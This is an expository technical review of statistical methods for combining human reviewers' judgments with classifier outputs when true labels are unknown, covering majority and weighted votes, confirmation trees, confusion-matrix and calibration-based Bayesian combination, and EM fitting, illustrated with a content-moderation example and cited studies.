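# Combining human judgments and model predictions when the right answer is unknown

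## The problem, the data and the basic assumptions

People and AI models often judge the same case separately. When they disagree, someone has to settle on one answer, often with no way to check who was right. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, at first with medical records. Their methods now range from a plain vote to models that estimate the answers and each judge's reliability at the same time. Each method depends on assumptions about how the judges err, most importantly that they do not make the same mistakes.

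In a hypothetical example, two human reviewers, A and B, and a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) separately decide whether each post on an online platform breaks a particular rule. A is right on 80% of posts, B on 70% and the classifier on 90%. Each is equally accurate on posts that break the rule and posts that don't, so A misses 20% of the violations and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless posts. Given whether a post breaks the rule, an error by one of them makes an error by another no more or less likely. The operator of the system knows none of this and must produce a final yes or no for each post from the three judgments alone.

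The fourth column should contain the *target decision*, which is the answer to be estimated for each case by combining judgments. *Ground truth* is the correct target decision, when someone can observe it. A *rater* is any source of a judgment, human or model, and an *independent judgment* is one that a rater makes without seeing the other raters' answers. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system at Meta that combines human and model judgments. Reviewers mark content as violating or not, a classifier supplies a score between 0 and 1, and each item typically gets no more than three human answers.

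### Why nobody can look up the answer

Datasets never record some of the things people reason about directly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions the toxicity of a comment and a patient's disease status as examples. A dataset contains only a proxy for them, such as an annotator's rating or a test result, and the proxy can differ from what it stands for. For example, a treatment programme may raise the cost of a patient's care while improving the patient's health, which makes cost a poor proxy for medical need. Outcomes can also be missing because of a decision, as when a lender rejects an applicant and never learns whether they would have repaid.

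In other cases the right answer can be found, but only with effort. Candès and Ilyas (2025) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* that raw images and text are easy to collect, while good labels take experts time and effort. The problem is worse when the cases of interest are rare. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content on Meta's platforms, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so a random sample of 10,000 posts would typically contain fewer than ten of them.

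The right answer can also arrive too late. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that card fraud comes to light days or weeks after the transaction, and that clinical outcomes can take months or years. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) warn in *Model Evaluation in the Dark* that dropping the cases that are still unlabelled generally biases an estimate of accuracy unless the labels are missing completely at random. For example, if fraud on rarely used cards is discovered last, an early accuracy estimate mostly reflects performance on frequently used cards.

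The problem is hardest when the only reference is expert opinion and the experts disagree. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied skin conditions for which the reference was a set of differential diagnoses, the conditions that each expert considered possible. The standard practice of reducing these to one label per case severely overstated the performance of the AI models they evaluated, because it discarded the experts' doubts and disagreements. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that when the criteria are ambiguous, or raters disagree on principle, many items may have no single correct rating.

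### A hidden fact or a panel's verdict

The operator can avoid this problem by asking what a particular group of people would decide about a post, instead of whether it really breaks the rule. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) defines the correct answer this way, as the option with the most votes in a fixed pool of experts, with ties broken at random. Its example is a hospital that regards the consensus of its own radiologists as the ideal and wants to consult only as many of them as each image requires.

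The two targets can have different correct answers for the same case. Suppose three members of the platform's five-person policy panel clear a post that does break the rule. "Violation" is then correct if the target is the fact, but wrong if the target is the panel's verdict. A panel target has a practical advantage, since the operator can always obtain the correct answer by convening and paying the panel, whereas no budget may be enough to uncover a hidden fact. However, high accuracy at predicting the panel is no evidence that the panel judges well. The panel also needs an exact description, because a change in its members, size or tie rule changes what counts as correct. For reviewers A and B and the classifier, the target is the fact, and their figures of 80%, 70% and 90% refer to it.

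### What the raters supply

A rater may give a bare label ("breaks the rule"), a label with a degree of confidence, or a probability for every class, such as 0.85 for a violation and 0.15 for none. Classifiers usually produce probabilities, while people usually give labels. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) ask their human raters only for labels because, they argue, people find it difficult and slow to state their confidence accurately. By contrast, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combines people's confidence ratings with probabilities derived from a language model's scores. A language model can also classify the same item differently on different runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*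 (2025) treats that variation as measurement error, much like inconsistency among human raters.

**Confusion matrix.** A confusion matrix is a table of how often a rater gives each answer for each true answer. It shows which mistakes the rater makes, which a single accuracy figure does not. With two classes, two numbers are enough to describe it: *sensitivity*, the share of actual positives that the rater calls positive, and *specificity*, the share of actual negatives that the rater calls negative. Reviewer A's are both 80%. Converting these rates to counts also requires the share of posts that break the rule. The example here uses 1,000 posts, of which 200 break it.

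| Rater | 200 violating posts: flagged / cleared | 800 harmless posts: flagged / cleared | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 160 / 40 | 160 / 640 | 50% |
| Reviewer B | 140 / 60 | 240 / 560 | 37% |
| Classifier | 180 / 20 | 80 / 720 | 69% |

A is right 80% of the time, but half the posts it flags are harmless. Harmless posts outnumber violating ones four to one, so a modest error rate on the harmless posts produces as many false flags as true ones.

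**Calibration.** A rater is calibrated if stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. This sounds like one property, but it depends on which cases one averages over. Suppose the classifier attaches 90% confidence to each of its 1,000 answers. It is right on 900 of them, so the figure holds overall. Split the answers by type and it fails twice: the classifier's 260 flags are right 69% of the time and its 740 clearances 97% of the time. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, build this into their definition. They require that

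f_y(x) = P(y | Φ(x)),

where f_y(x) is the probability that the rater assigns to answer y in case x, and Φ(x) is the group to which the case belongs. If all posts form one group, a program that gives every post a 20% chance of being a violation is perfectly calibrated and of no use for telling posts apart. If every distinguishable post forms its own group, calibration means that the program knows the exact probability for each one. So a claim that a model is calibrated means little until one knows the groups.

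**Conditional independence.** This is the assumption that, for cases with the same true answer, one rater's error carries no information about another's. It permits multiplication. For answers a, b and c from the three raters and a true answer y,

P(a, b, c | y) = P(a | y) × P(b | y) × P(c | y).

Reviewer A misses 20% of the 200 violations and reviewer B misses 30%. If their errors are independent, we expect both to miss 6% of the violations, or 12. If all 40 of A's misses are also among B's 60, both miss 40. Each reviewer's confusion matrix is the same in either case, so individual error rates aren't enough to determine how many violations both reviewers miss.

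Even when their errors are conditionally independent, A and B agree more often than unrelated raters would, because both respond to the truth. A flags 320 of the 1,000 posts and B flags 380. If their answers were unrelated, they would have about 122 flagged posts in common, but they have 160 (112 violating and 48 harmless). Kerrigan and colleagues say the assumption of conditional independence is unlikely to hold exactly, though they found fairly weak dependence in the two image datasets they used.

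### Combining judgments and giving advice

Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three ways to organise the work. In assistance, a person sees the model's output and then decides. In delegation, a rule sends each case to the model or to the person. For example, content moderators often let a model handle obvious violations and keep ambiguous posts for people. In combination, the person and the model each give an answer, and a formula or a vote combines their answers into one.

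Most experiments have studied assistance, and their results do not carry over to combination. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to look for what other researchers call *complementarity*, a combination of human and model that is more accurate than either alone. On average, the joint systems did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 on a standardised scale (Hedges' g, roughly the difference in standard deviations), although they did better than unaided people by 0.64. But in more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the finding is mostly about how people use advice. It may be too pessimistic even about that. A reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that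 most of them lacked design features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better joint results, though the reanalysis treats this as tentative.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) suggests that comparing statistical combination with advice-taking can show why a person and a model fail to do better together than either does alone. If a formula applied to their separate judgments beats both of them, but a person advised by the model does not, the useful information was there and the person failed to use it. If the formula also fails, the person and the model may be too unequal in skill or too alike in their errors.

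Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, ran a comparison of this sort on ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. In their alternative to advice, a person and an AI system judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People given advice tended to keep their first opinion, and switched in only 34% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and was right. The alternative called on a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from that extra judgment rather than from judging separately.

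The same data show that judgments made separately are not necessarily conditionally independent. The second person did not see the AI's answer, yet chose correctly in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Keeping raters apart stops them from copying one another, but they can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

### Three uses of labels

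True labels enter the work at three points, and a claim to do without them may concern only one.

The first step is to train the model. The platform's classifier may have learned from 50,000 posts that specialists labelled two years ago. The next step is to fit the combination. To find out that A is right 80% of the time, the operator needs posts that A has judged and whose true status is known. A hundred such posts would give an estimate with a standard error of four percentage points. Testing the result takes further labelled posts that were not used for training or fitting, because a combination tuned to a set of cases will tend to look better on those cases than on new ones.

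Kerrigan and colleagues keep these uses separate. They train the classifiers on one set of images, then divide the remaining images, using 70% to fit the combination and 30% to test it. One version of their method treats the true labels as unknown during fitting, but its classifier learned from true labels and its reported error rates were measured against them. The tie-breaking scheme of Berger and colleagues has nothing to fit, but the evidence for it also comes from cases with known answers. An operator who has no labels for testing can use such a method but cannot confirm that it works on their own posts. The usual remedy is an *audit sample*, a small set of cases for which the operator buys trustworthy labels to check the rest.

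Fitting models without labels goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* estimated the error rates of observers who compiled patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable. It used a *latent class model*, which treats the true answer as an unobserved variable that influences the raters' answers, and fitted it with the *EM algorithm*, which alternates between estimating the true answers and the raters' error rates. Researchers later applied the approach to crowdsourcing, where many paid or volunteer annotators label the same items, and then began to include classifiers as additional raters.

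Such a procedure can succeed only if the quantity it estimates, such as a rater's accuracy, is *identified*, meaning that an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine its value. A's answers alone do not identify A's accuracy. A flags 32% of posts, but a reviewer who made no errors would also flag 32% on a platform where 32% of posts broke the rule.

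## Voting and tie-breaking rules that need no fitting

An operator with no labelled posts can still use a majority vote, which takes the answer that most raters gave and needs no estimate of how good each rater is. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and almost certain to be right with enough voters. Three people who are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% by majority vote, and five reach 94.2%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three people who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2% by majority vote.

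Reviewers A and B and the classifier differ in accuracy, so one has to go through the combinations. On 1,000 posts, with conditionally independent errors, they would occur this often:

| Who is right | Posts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 504 | right |
| A and the classifier | 216 | right |
| B and the classifier | 126 | right |
| A and B | 56 | right |
| Only the classifier | 54 | wrong |
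| Only A | 24 | wrong |
| Only B | 14 | wrong |
| Nobody | 6 | wrong |

The majority is right on 902 posts, or 90.2%, and the classifier alone would be right on 900. The vote differs from the classifier only on the 110 posts where A and B both contradict it. The two reviewers are right on 56 of those and wrong on 54, so their 2,000 judgments add a net two correct answers.

### Asking a second person only after a disagreement

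Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed a cheaper procedure, now known as the *hybrid confirmation tree*. It is the tie-breaking scheme described earlier, in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. With two possible answers, the result always matches a majority vote of all three, because two raters who agree already form a majority and a third vote settles any split. (With more than two answers the match can fail, since the second person may pick something nobody else chose.)

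A and the classifier disagree on 260 of 1,000 posts, so if A judges every post and B breaks the ties, the operator needs 1,260 human judgments instead of 2,000. If B goes first, the total rises to 1,340, because B disagrees with the classifier more often. The verdicts are the same in either order. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping experts whose time is scarce for the tie-breaks. On this platform, A would then judge 340 posts instead of 1,000, but the operator would need 80 more human judgments overall.

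To find the tree's accuracy, suppose that each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, add up the three ways of reaching the right answer:

- The first person and the AI are both right: pq.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: p(1 − q)p.
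- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − p)qp.

So the accuracy is pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Accuracy of each person | Three people voting | Confirmation tree | People consulted per case in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 86.8% | 1.34 |
| 75% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 1.30 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 92.8% | 1.26 |

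The tree is more accurate than three people voting whenever the AI is more accurate than each person. Beating the AI alone is harder, because when two people agree against it, they must be right more often than wrong. This requires p²(1 − q) > (1 − p)²q, where p is each person's accuracy and q is the AI's. If q is 0.9, each person must be right more than 75% of the time.

Without labels, the operator can't tell which row of the table applies. The tree is 2.8 points better than the AI alone when people are 80% accurate and 3.2 points worse when they are 70% accurate, but it runs the same way in both cases. The rate at which one person agrees with the AI doesn't identify the row either. Agreement of 74% is equally consistent with a person at 80% and an AI at 90%, or a person at 90% and an AI at 80%.

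Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets with known answers, covering skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, it was more accurate than a majority of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and took 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the people. The raters agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent, which narrows the range in which the tree can beat the AI. An operator who cared only about accuracy would have used the AI alone. The tree's advantages in these datasets are that it needs fewer human judgments than a panel and that a person still approves every decision, which some laws and institutions require.

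Other ways of combining human and AI answers have a similar limit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found gains of 1.3 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks, mainly where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people and people were reasonably accurate themselves. Combining their answers changed little where the AI was much more accurate or where both did badly.

When the classifier produces probabilities, the operator can also choose the threshold above which it flags a post. If the threshold is so low that the classifier flags everything, one reviewer's flag is enough to flag a post. A and B would then catch 188 of the 200 violations and wrongly flag 352 of the 800 harmless posts. If the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, both reviewers must flag a post, which catches 112 violations with 48 false flags. The ordinary majority vote falls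 between these, catching 180 violations with 78 false flags.

For each dataset, Berger and colleagues picked the threshold that made the tree most accurate. The results held up when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others. Either way, choosing a good threshold requires labeled cases, although the rest of the tree needs no fitting.

### Weighting the votes

A majority vote gives reviewer B as much say as the classifier, which makes a third as many errors. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, discuss the best possible correction, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. It assumes that the raters err independently, that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that everyone's accuracy is known. Each rater then gets the weight

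w = log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. The answer with the larger total weight wins, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average.

With natural logarithms, A's weight is 1.386, B's is 0.847 and the classifier's is 2.197. A and B together outweigh the classifier only slightly, by 2.23 to 2.20, so the optimal vote here gives the same answers as a plain majority. This follows from the first table, where the odds that the two reviewers are right when they contradict the classifier are 56 to 54. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two totals.

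The weights also explain why the tree fails with weaker people. Two people at 70% have a combined weight of 1.69, yet the tree lets them overrule an AI with a weight of 2.20. If all raters are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the plain majority is then optimal. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the opposite answer.

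In practice the accuracies are estimates, and small errors in them can change the best rule. If A were right 79% of the time instead of 80%, the reviewers' total would fall to 2.17, and it would be best to follow the classifier on every post. With a hundred labelled posts, the standard error is four points, far too large to distinguish 79% from 80%. With very small samples, a weight can also become infinite, because a reviewer who gets ten test posts out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of 100%. For such samples Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which stays finite but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding rater.

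The assumption that both answers are equally likely is wrong for the platform, where one post in five breaks the rule. Adding log(0.2/0.8), or −1.386, to the total for "violation" corrects this, and has the same effect as an extra reviewer, as accurate as A, who votes to clear every post. A flag then requires the classifier and at least one of the two real reviewers, whereas before, the two reviewers could outvote the classifier.

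Accuracy rises from 90.2% to 93.4%. False flags fall from 78 to 35, but violations caught also fall, from 180 to 169, so an operator who cares more about missed violations than false flags might keep the plain majority. Berend and Kontorovich think the balance of the two answers is easy to estimate and that independence is the assumption that really restricts the result. But an operator without labels can't get even that balance directly from the data, since A flags 32% of posts when only 20% break the rule.

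### Tie-breaking compared with advice

The usual alternative to the tree is AI advice. Berger and colleagues compared the two in *Beyond AI advice*, using over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The ten datasets covered skin cancer, deepfakes, colonoscopy videos, news headlines, reviews and rearrest. Pooled over all ten, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The difference was largest for fake hotel reviews and negligible for beer reviews.

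In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the least accurate third did 8 points better with the tree than with advice, and the most accurate third did 1.9 points better. But people paired with someone from the least accurate third did slightly worse with the tree than with advice.

A small change to the formula shows where the tree's advantage over advice comes from. Let s be the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts, and r the share of wrong opposing advice that the person rejects. The accuracy of advice is then

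pq + p(1 − q)r + (1 − p)qs.

The tree's formula is the same with p in place of both r and s. So an advised person has to judge when to trust the AI, while a tie-breaker only has to judge the case. The measured rates were:

| When person and AI disagree | Share of all cases | Final answer right with advice | Final answer right with tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

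Per 100 cases, advice resolves about 17.5 disagreements correctly and the tree about 21, and this difference accounts for most of the pooled gain. Tie-breakers were poor at catching the AI's mistakes, but the tree still did better because the AI was right in 77% of all cases and in most of the disagreements. If the AI had been wrong in more than about 53% of the disagreements and people had behaved the same way, advice would have done better.

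People's reluctance to follow good advice is consistent with an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), which found that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information.

Four of the ten datasets included versions in which the AI also explained its answer, for instance by highlighting influential words, which might help people tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues made 16 comparisons using these versions, covering a further 50,390 decisions. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three.

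All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Tie-breakers with that accuracy do little better than chance, and if errors are independent, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70%. The tree's largest gain over plain advice also came from these reviews, but in the version that told people how accurate the AI was, advice beat the tree by 6 points. The result therefore depends heavily on how the advice is presented.

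Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a condition that covers both arrangements, provided the procedure always accepts an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Such a procedure is more accurate than either of them exactly when it is right more often than wrong both when it chooses the person's answer over the AI's and when it chooses the AI's over the person's. With A judging first and B breaking ties, the tree is right on 56 posts and wrong on 54 when it chooses the person's answer, and right on 126 and wrong on 24 when it chooses the AI's.

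Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the unaided doctors and the AI in only three of the studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were wrong more often than right. In a study of knee scans, for example, doctors who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

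### From recorded judgments to real arbitration

Berger and colleagues measured the tree's gains by recombining recorded judgments from labelled datasets. They took pairs of people who had judged the same case without AI, applied the tree's rule to their answers and the AI's, and counted how often the outcome was right. Nobody in these datasets actually broke a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, might see the earlier opinions and would mostly face difficult cases.

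Breast screening in Britain offers a test with real arbitrators, because two readers examine each mammogram and arbitrators settle disputes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, as the tree does, while the other also arbitrates when both readers want to recall a woman. Unlike the tie-breakers in the recombined data, these arbitrators could see the AI's marks on the images and the human readers' decisions.

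After arbitration, the person and the AI together had a sensitivity of 49.2%, against 48.0% for two people. Both figures are low because they count cancers found up to 39 months later. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two people. The study's test showed that the arrangement with AI was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure.

The arbitrators correctly overruled 73.8% of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, but they also dismissed 93 cancers it had flagged. Some of those dismissals had a good reason, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position.

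The total workload fell, but some of it shifted to arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. If one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time there still fell by 36%. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old records may underestimate the added arbitration, although Warren and colleagues found increases broadly in line with earlier simulations.

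Arbitrators' responses to an AI are harder to simulate. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the AI's apparent advantage in early detection.

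## Combining one person's label with a model's probabilities

A vote turns a classifier's probability into a yes or no, so a post with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with a score of 0.99. With only one person and one model, a weighted vote always matches the rater with the larger weight, so it can never be more accurate than that rater. Kerrigan and colleagues instead combine the person's label with the model's probability for each case. The result can then follow the person when the probability is near 0.5 and the model when it is close to 0 or 1.

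### The rule

Let h be the person's label, m the model's probabilities and y the true answer. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | h, m) ∝ P(h | y, m) × P(y | m),

where ∝ means that the results for all classes still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Under conditional independence, P(h | y, m) reduces to P(h | y), which is an entry in the person's confusion matrix. If the model is also calibrated, P(y | m) is simply the probability that it assigns to y. Write φ_ij for the chance that the person answers i when the truth is j, and m_j for the calibrated probability of j. The rule is then

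P(y = j | h = i, m) = φ_ij m_j / Σ_k φ_ik m_k.

Suppose the model gives a post a 0.7 probability of breaking the rule, and reviewer A clears it. A is 80% accurate, so "violation" scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and "harmless" scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Dividing 0.14 by the sum of the two scores gives a 0.37 probability of a violation, so the post stays up. If A had flagged it, the probability would have been 0.90. When the model disagrees with a reviewer this accurate, the combined result follows the model only if its confidence is above 80%.

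Unlike the weighted vote, this rule needs no separate correction for how rare violations are. A calibrated probability already accounts for that rarity, so adding the correction would count it twice.

With more than two classes, the confusion matrix also shows which mistakes a person tends to make. In one of Kerrigan and colleagues' examples, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear as a dog. The classifier gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78, and combining this with the person's label lowered it only to 0.74.

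*PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the rule by Singh and colleagues that handles several people by multiplying in one confusion-matrix entry per person. This version also assumes that people's errors are independent of one another. If reviewer B flags the post that A cleared, "violation" scores 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 and "harmless" scores 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072, so the probability of a violation rises to 0.58.

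Mallela and colleagues also predict a person's label before asking for it, to choose whom to consult. If the model's probability is 0.7, A will flag the post with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. They estimate the confusion matrices from cases with known answers, but the same equation can be used to estimate a matrix without known answers, as explained below.

### Correcting the model's confidence

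The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by the same number, the temperature T, before this conversion. With two classes, this divides the logarithm of the odds by T, so a temperature above 1 moves the probabilities towards 0.5 and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. For example, a temperature of 1.58 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2.

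Kerrigan and colleagues take the method from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which justifies it by showing that temperature scaling yields the probabilities with the highest entropy, meaning the least committed, among all those for which the average score of the true class matches the average score that the probabilities predict.

As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, temperature scaling never changes the model's own accuracy, because the most probable class stays the same. But it can change the combined answer. Suppose the model gives a violation a probability of 0.85 and A clears the post. The rule yields 0.59, so the post is classed as a violation. If the model is overconfident and T should be 1.58, scaling lowers the 0.85 to 0.75, the rule yields 0.43, and the post stays up.

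A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. The platform's classifier was overconfident when it flagged posts (69% right at a stated 90%) and underconfident when it cleared them, so its flags need a temperature of 2.7 and its clearances need 0.6. If the classifier flags a post and A clears it, an operator who uses the uncorrected 0.9 will compute a 0.69 probability of a violation, when the correct probability is 0.36.

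Kerrigan and colleagues prove a related bound. If the errors are conditionally independent, the average error in the rule's unscaled products is at most the error in the confusion matrix plus the model's remaining calibration error. Enough labelled cases can make the error in the matrix arbitrarily small, but they don't reduce the calibration error if no temperature fits the model.

### Why equally accurate models can combine differently

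Suppose two models are both calibrated and both right on 75% of posts. The first gives every answer with 75% confidence. The second gives half its answers with 95% confidence and half with 55%. A is right on 80% of posts, so a combination of A and the first model always uses A's answer and is right 80% of the time. A combination of A and the second model uses the model's answer on the confident half and A's answer on the rest. It is right on 95% of the confident half and 80% of the rest, or 87.5% overall.

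Kerrigan and colleagues express this through *confidence ratios*. The model's ratio is the odds it gives to the true answer, r_m = m_y / (1 − m_y). The person's ratio is r_h = φ_hy / (1 − φ_hy), where φ_hy is the chance of the label the person actually gave, given the true answer. For A, this is 4 when A is right and 0.25 when A is wrong. Their theorem puts the accuracy of the combination at

P(r_m × r_h > 1) or more,

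with equality for two classes. When A is wrong, a model that gives the true answer 95% has a ratio of 19, and 19 × 0.25 is well above 1, so the combination is right. A model that gives it 75% has a ratio of 3, and 3 × 0.25 falls short.

The theorem depends on an unstated assumption in its proof, that the chance of the person giving the same label under any other true answer is at most 1 − φ_hy. This holds for A, whose error rates are equal, but not for every reviewer. For example, a reviewer might flag 90% of violations and 50% of harmless posts, while the model gives every post a probability of 0.3 on a platform where 30% of posts are violations. The combination then clears every post and is right 70% of the time, although the formula puts its accuracy at 97% or more. The paper's appendix contains a safer version, which compares φ_hy with the largest entry for any other true answer. Mallela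 and colleagues choose people with a several-person form of the original formula, so the same caution applies to their selection method.

Temperature also affects the combination. For the uneven model, any temperature above about 2.1 brings its 95% answers below 80%, so the combined answer always matches A's and accuracy falls to 80%. A temperature below about 0.14 raises its 55% answers above 80%, so the combined answer always matches the model's and accuracy falls to 75%. Kerrigan and colleagues saw this pattern when they rescaled real classifiers. Making a classifier underconfident brought the combination's error rate close to the person's, and making it overconfident brought the rate close to the model's. Their fitted temperature gave a lower error rate than either extreme.

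### Fitting the rule with labelled cases

The person's confusion matrix has 100 entries with ten classes and 256 with sixteen. When there are few labelled cases, simple counting leaves many of these entries at zero. If the person never called a truck a ship in the sample, the rule gives "truck" zero probability whenever the person answers "ship", however high the model's probability for "truck" is.

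Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this with a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary cases added to the real ones. Suppose the prior for A amounts to ten imaginary violations, of which A caught eight. If A then catches all five violations in a small labelled sample, the estimated sensitivity is 13/15, or 87%, instead of 100%. Setting the prior requires no human judgments, because they make the person's most likely accuracy equal to the classifier's accuracy on its own training data. They also give the logarithm of the temperature a normal prior with mean 0.5, which centres the temperature on about 1.65, because they expect the classifier to be overconfident.

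They tested the method on two image datasets. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet-16H has photographs in sixteen classes, distorted at four levels of noise, with about 7,200 images at each level. The human answers came from online workers, and the researchers drew one answer at random for each image, so the "person" in these results is a composite of many people. The error rates below, in per cent, come from the fit with true labels, using roughly 5,000 labelled images in each case:

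| Images and classifier | Person | Model | Both as bare labels | Person + raw probabilities | Person + calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.62 | 11.28 | 4.70 | 4.40 | 3.83 |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62 | 6.10 | 4.71 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.62 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet-16H, least noise, VGG-19 | 9.99 | 11.10 | 6.78 | 7.52 | 6.03 |
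| ImageNet-16H, most noise, VGG-19 | 39.76 | 22.07 | 21.89 | 19.45 | 19.63 |

In these three CIFAR-10H rows, combining two labels without probabilities was slightly worse than using the better rater alone, but using the model's probabilities cut errors every time. Even ResNet-110, which made more than twice as many errors as the person, improved the person's answers. Calibration helped everywhere except on the noisiest images.

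The benefit shrank as the images became noisier. The combination made 40% fewer errors than the better of the two raters at the lowest noise level and 11% fewer at the highest. The person's and the model's errors also became more dependent. The conditional mutual information between their labels, which is zero under conditional independence, rose from 0.12 to 0.31. But the person also became much less accurate than the model on the noisiest images, so these results don't show how much of the decline in benefit came from dependence.

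Ten labelled images were enough for the combination to outperform both the person and the model. For ResNet-110, ten labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and 5,000 labels didn't reduce it meaningfully further. Ten images are too few to estimate a matrix with 100 entries well, so the estimates must have depended heavily on the prior. Logistic regression, a more flexible method that includes this rule as a special case, did better on ImageNet-16H, but only with several hundred labelled images.

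These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are image networks from the 2010s. The results also depended on a large number of true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on that dataset's standard labelled training images, and the ImageNet networks on a further 261,168 labelled images.

### Fitting without ground truth

Kerrigan and colleagues also fit the rule from pairs of human labels and model probabilities alone, with the EM algorithm. They start from a guess at the person's confusion matrix and the temperature, then repeat two steps:

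1. Apply the rule to every case, to get the current probability of each possible true answer.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels and re-estimate the parameters. The entry φ_ij becomes the total probability of class j among cases where the person answered i, divided by the total probability of class j among all cases. The new temperature is the one that makes the model's probabilities fit the fractional labels best.

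The priors enter in step 2, as they do in the fit with labels. This extends the method of Dawid and Skene, with a temperature in place of a confusion matrix for the model. (The version for many raters is the subject of the next section.)

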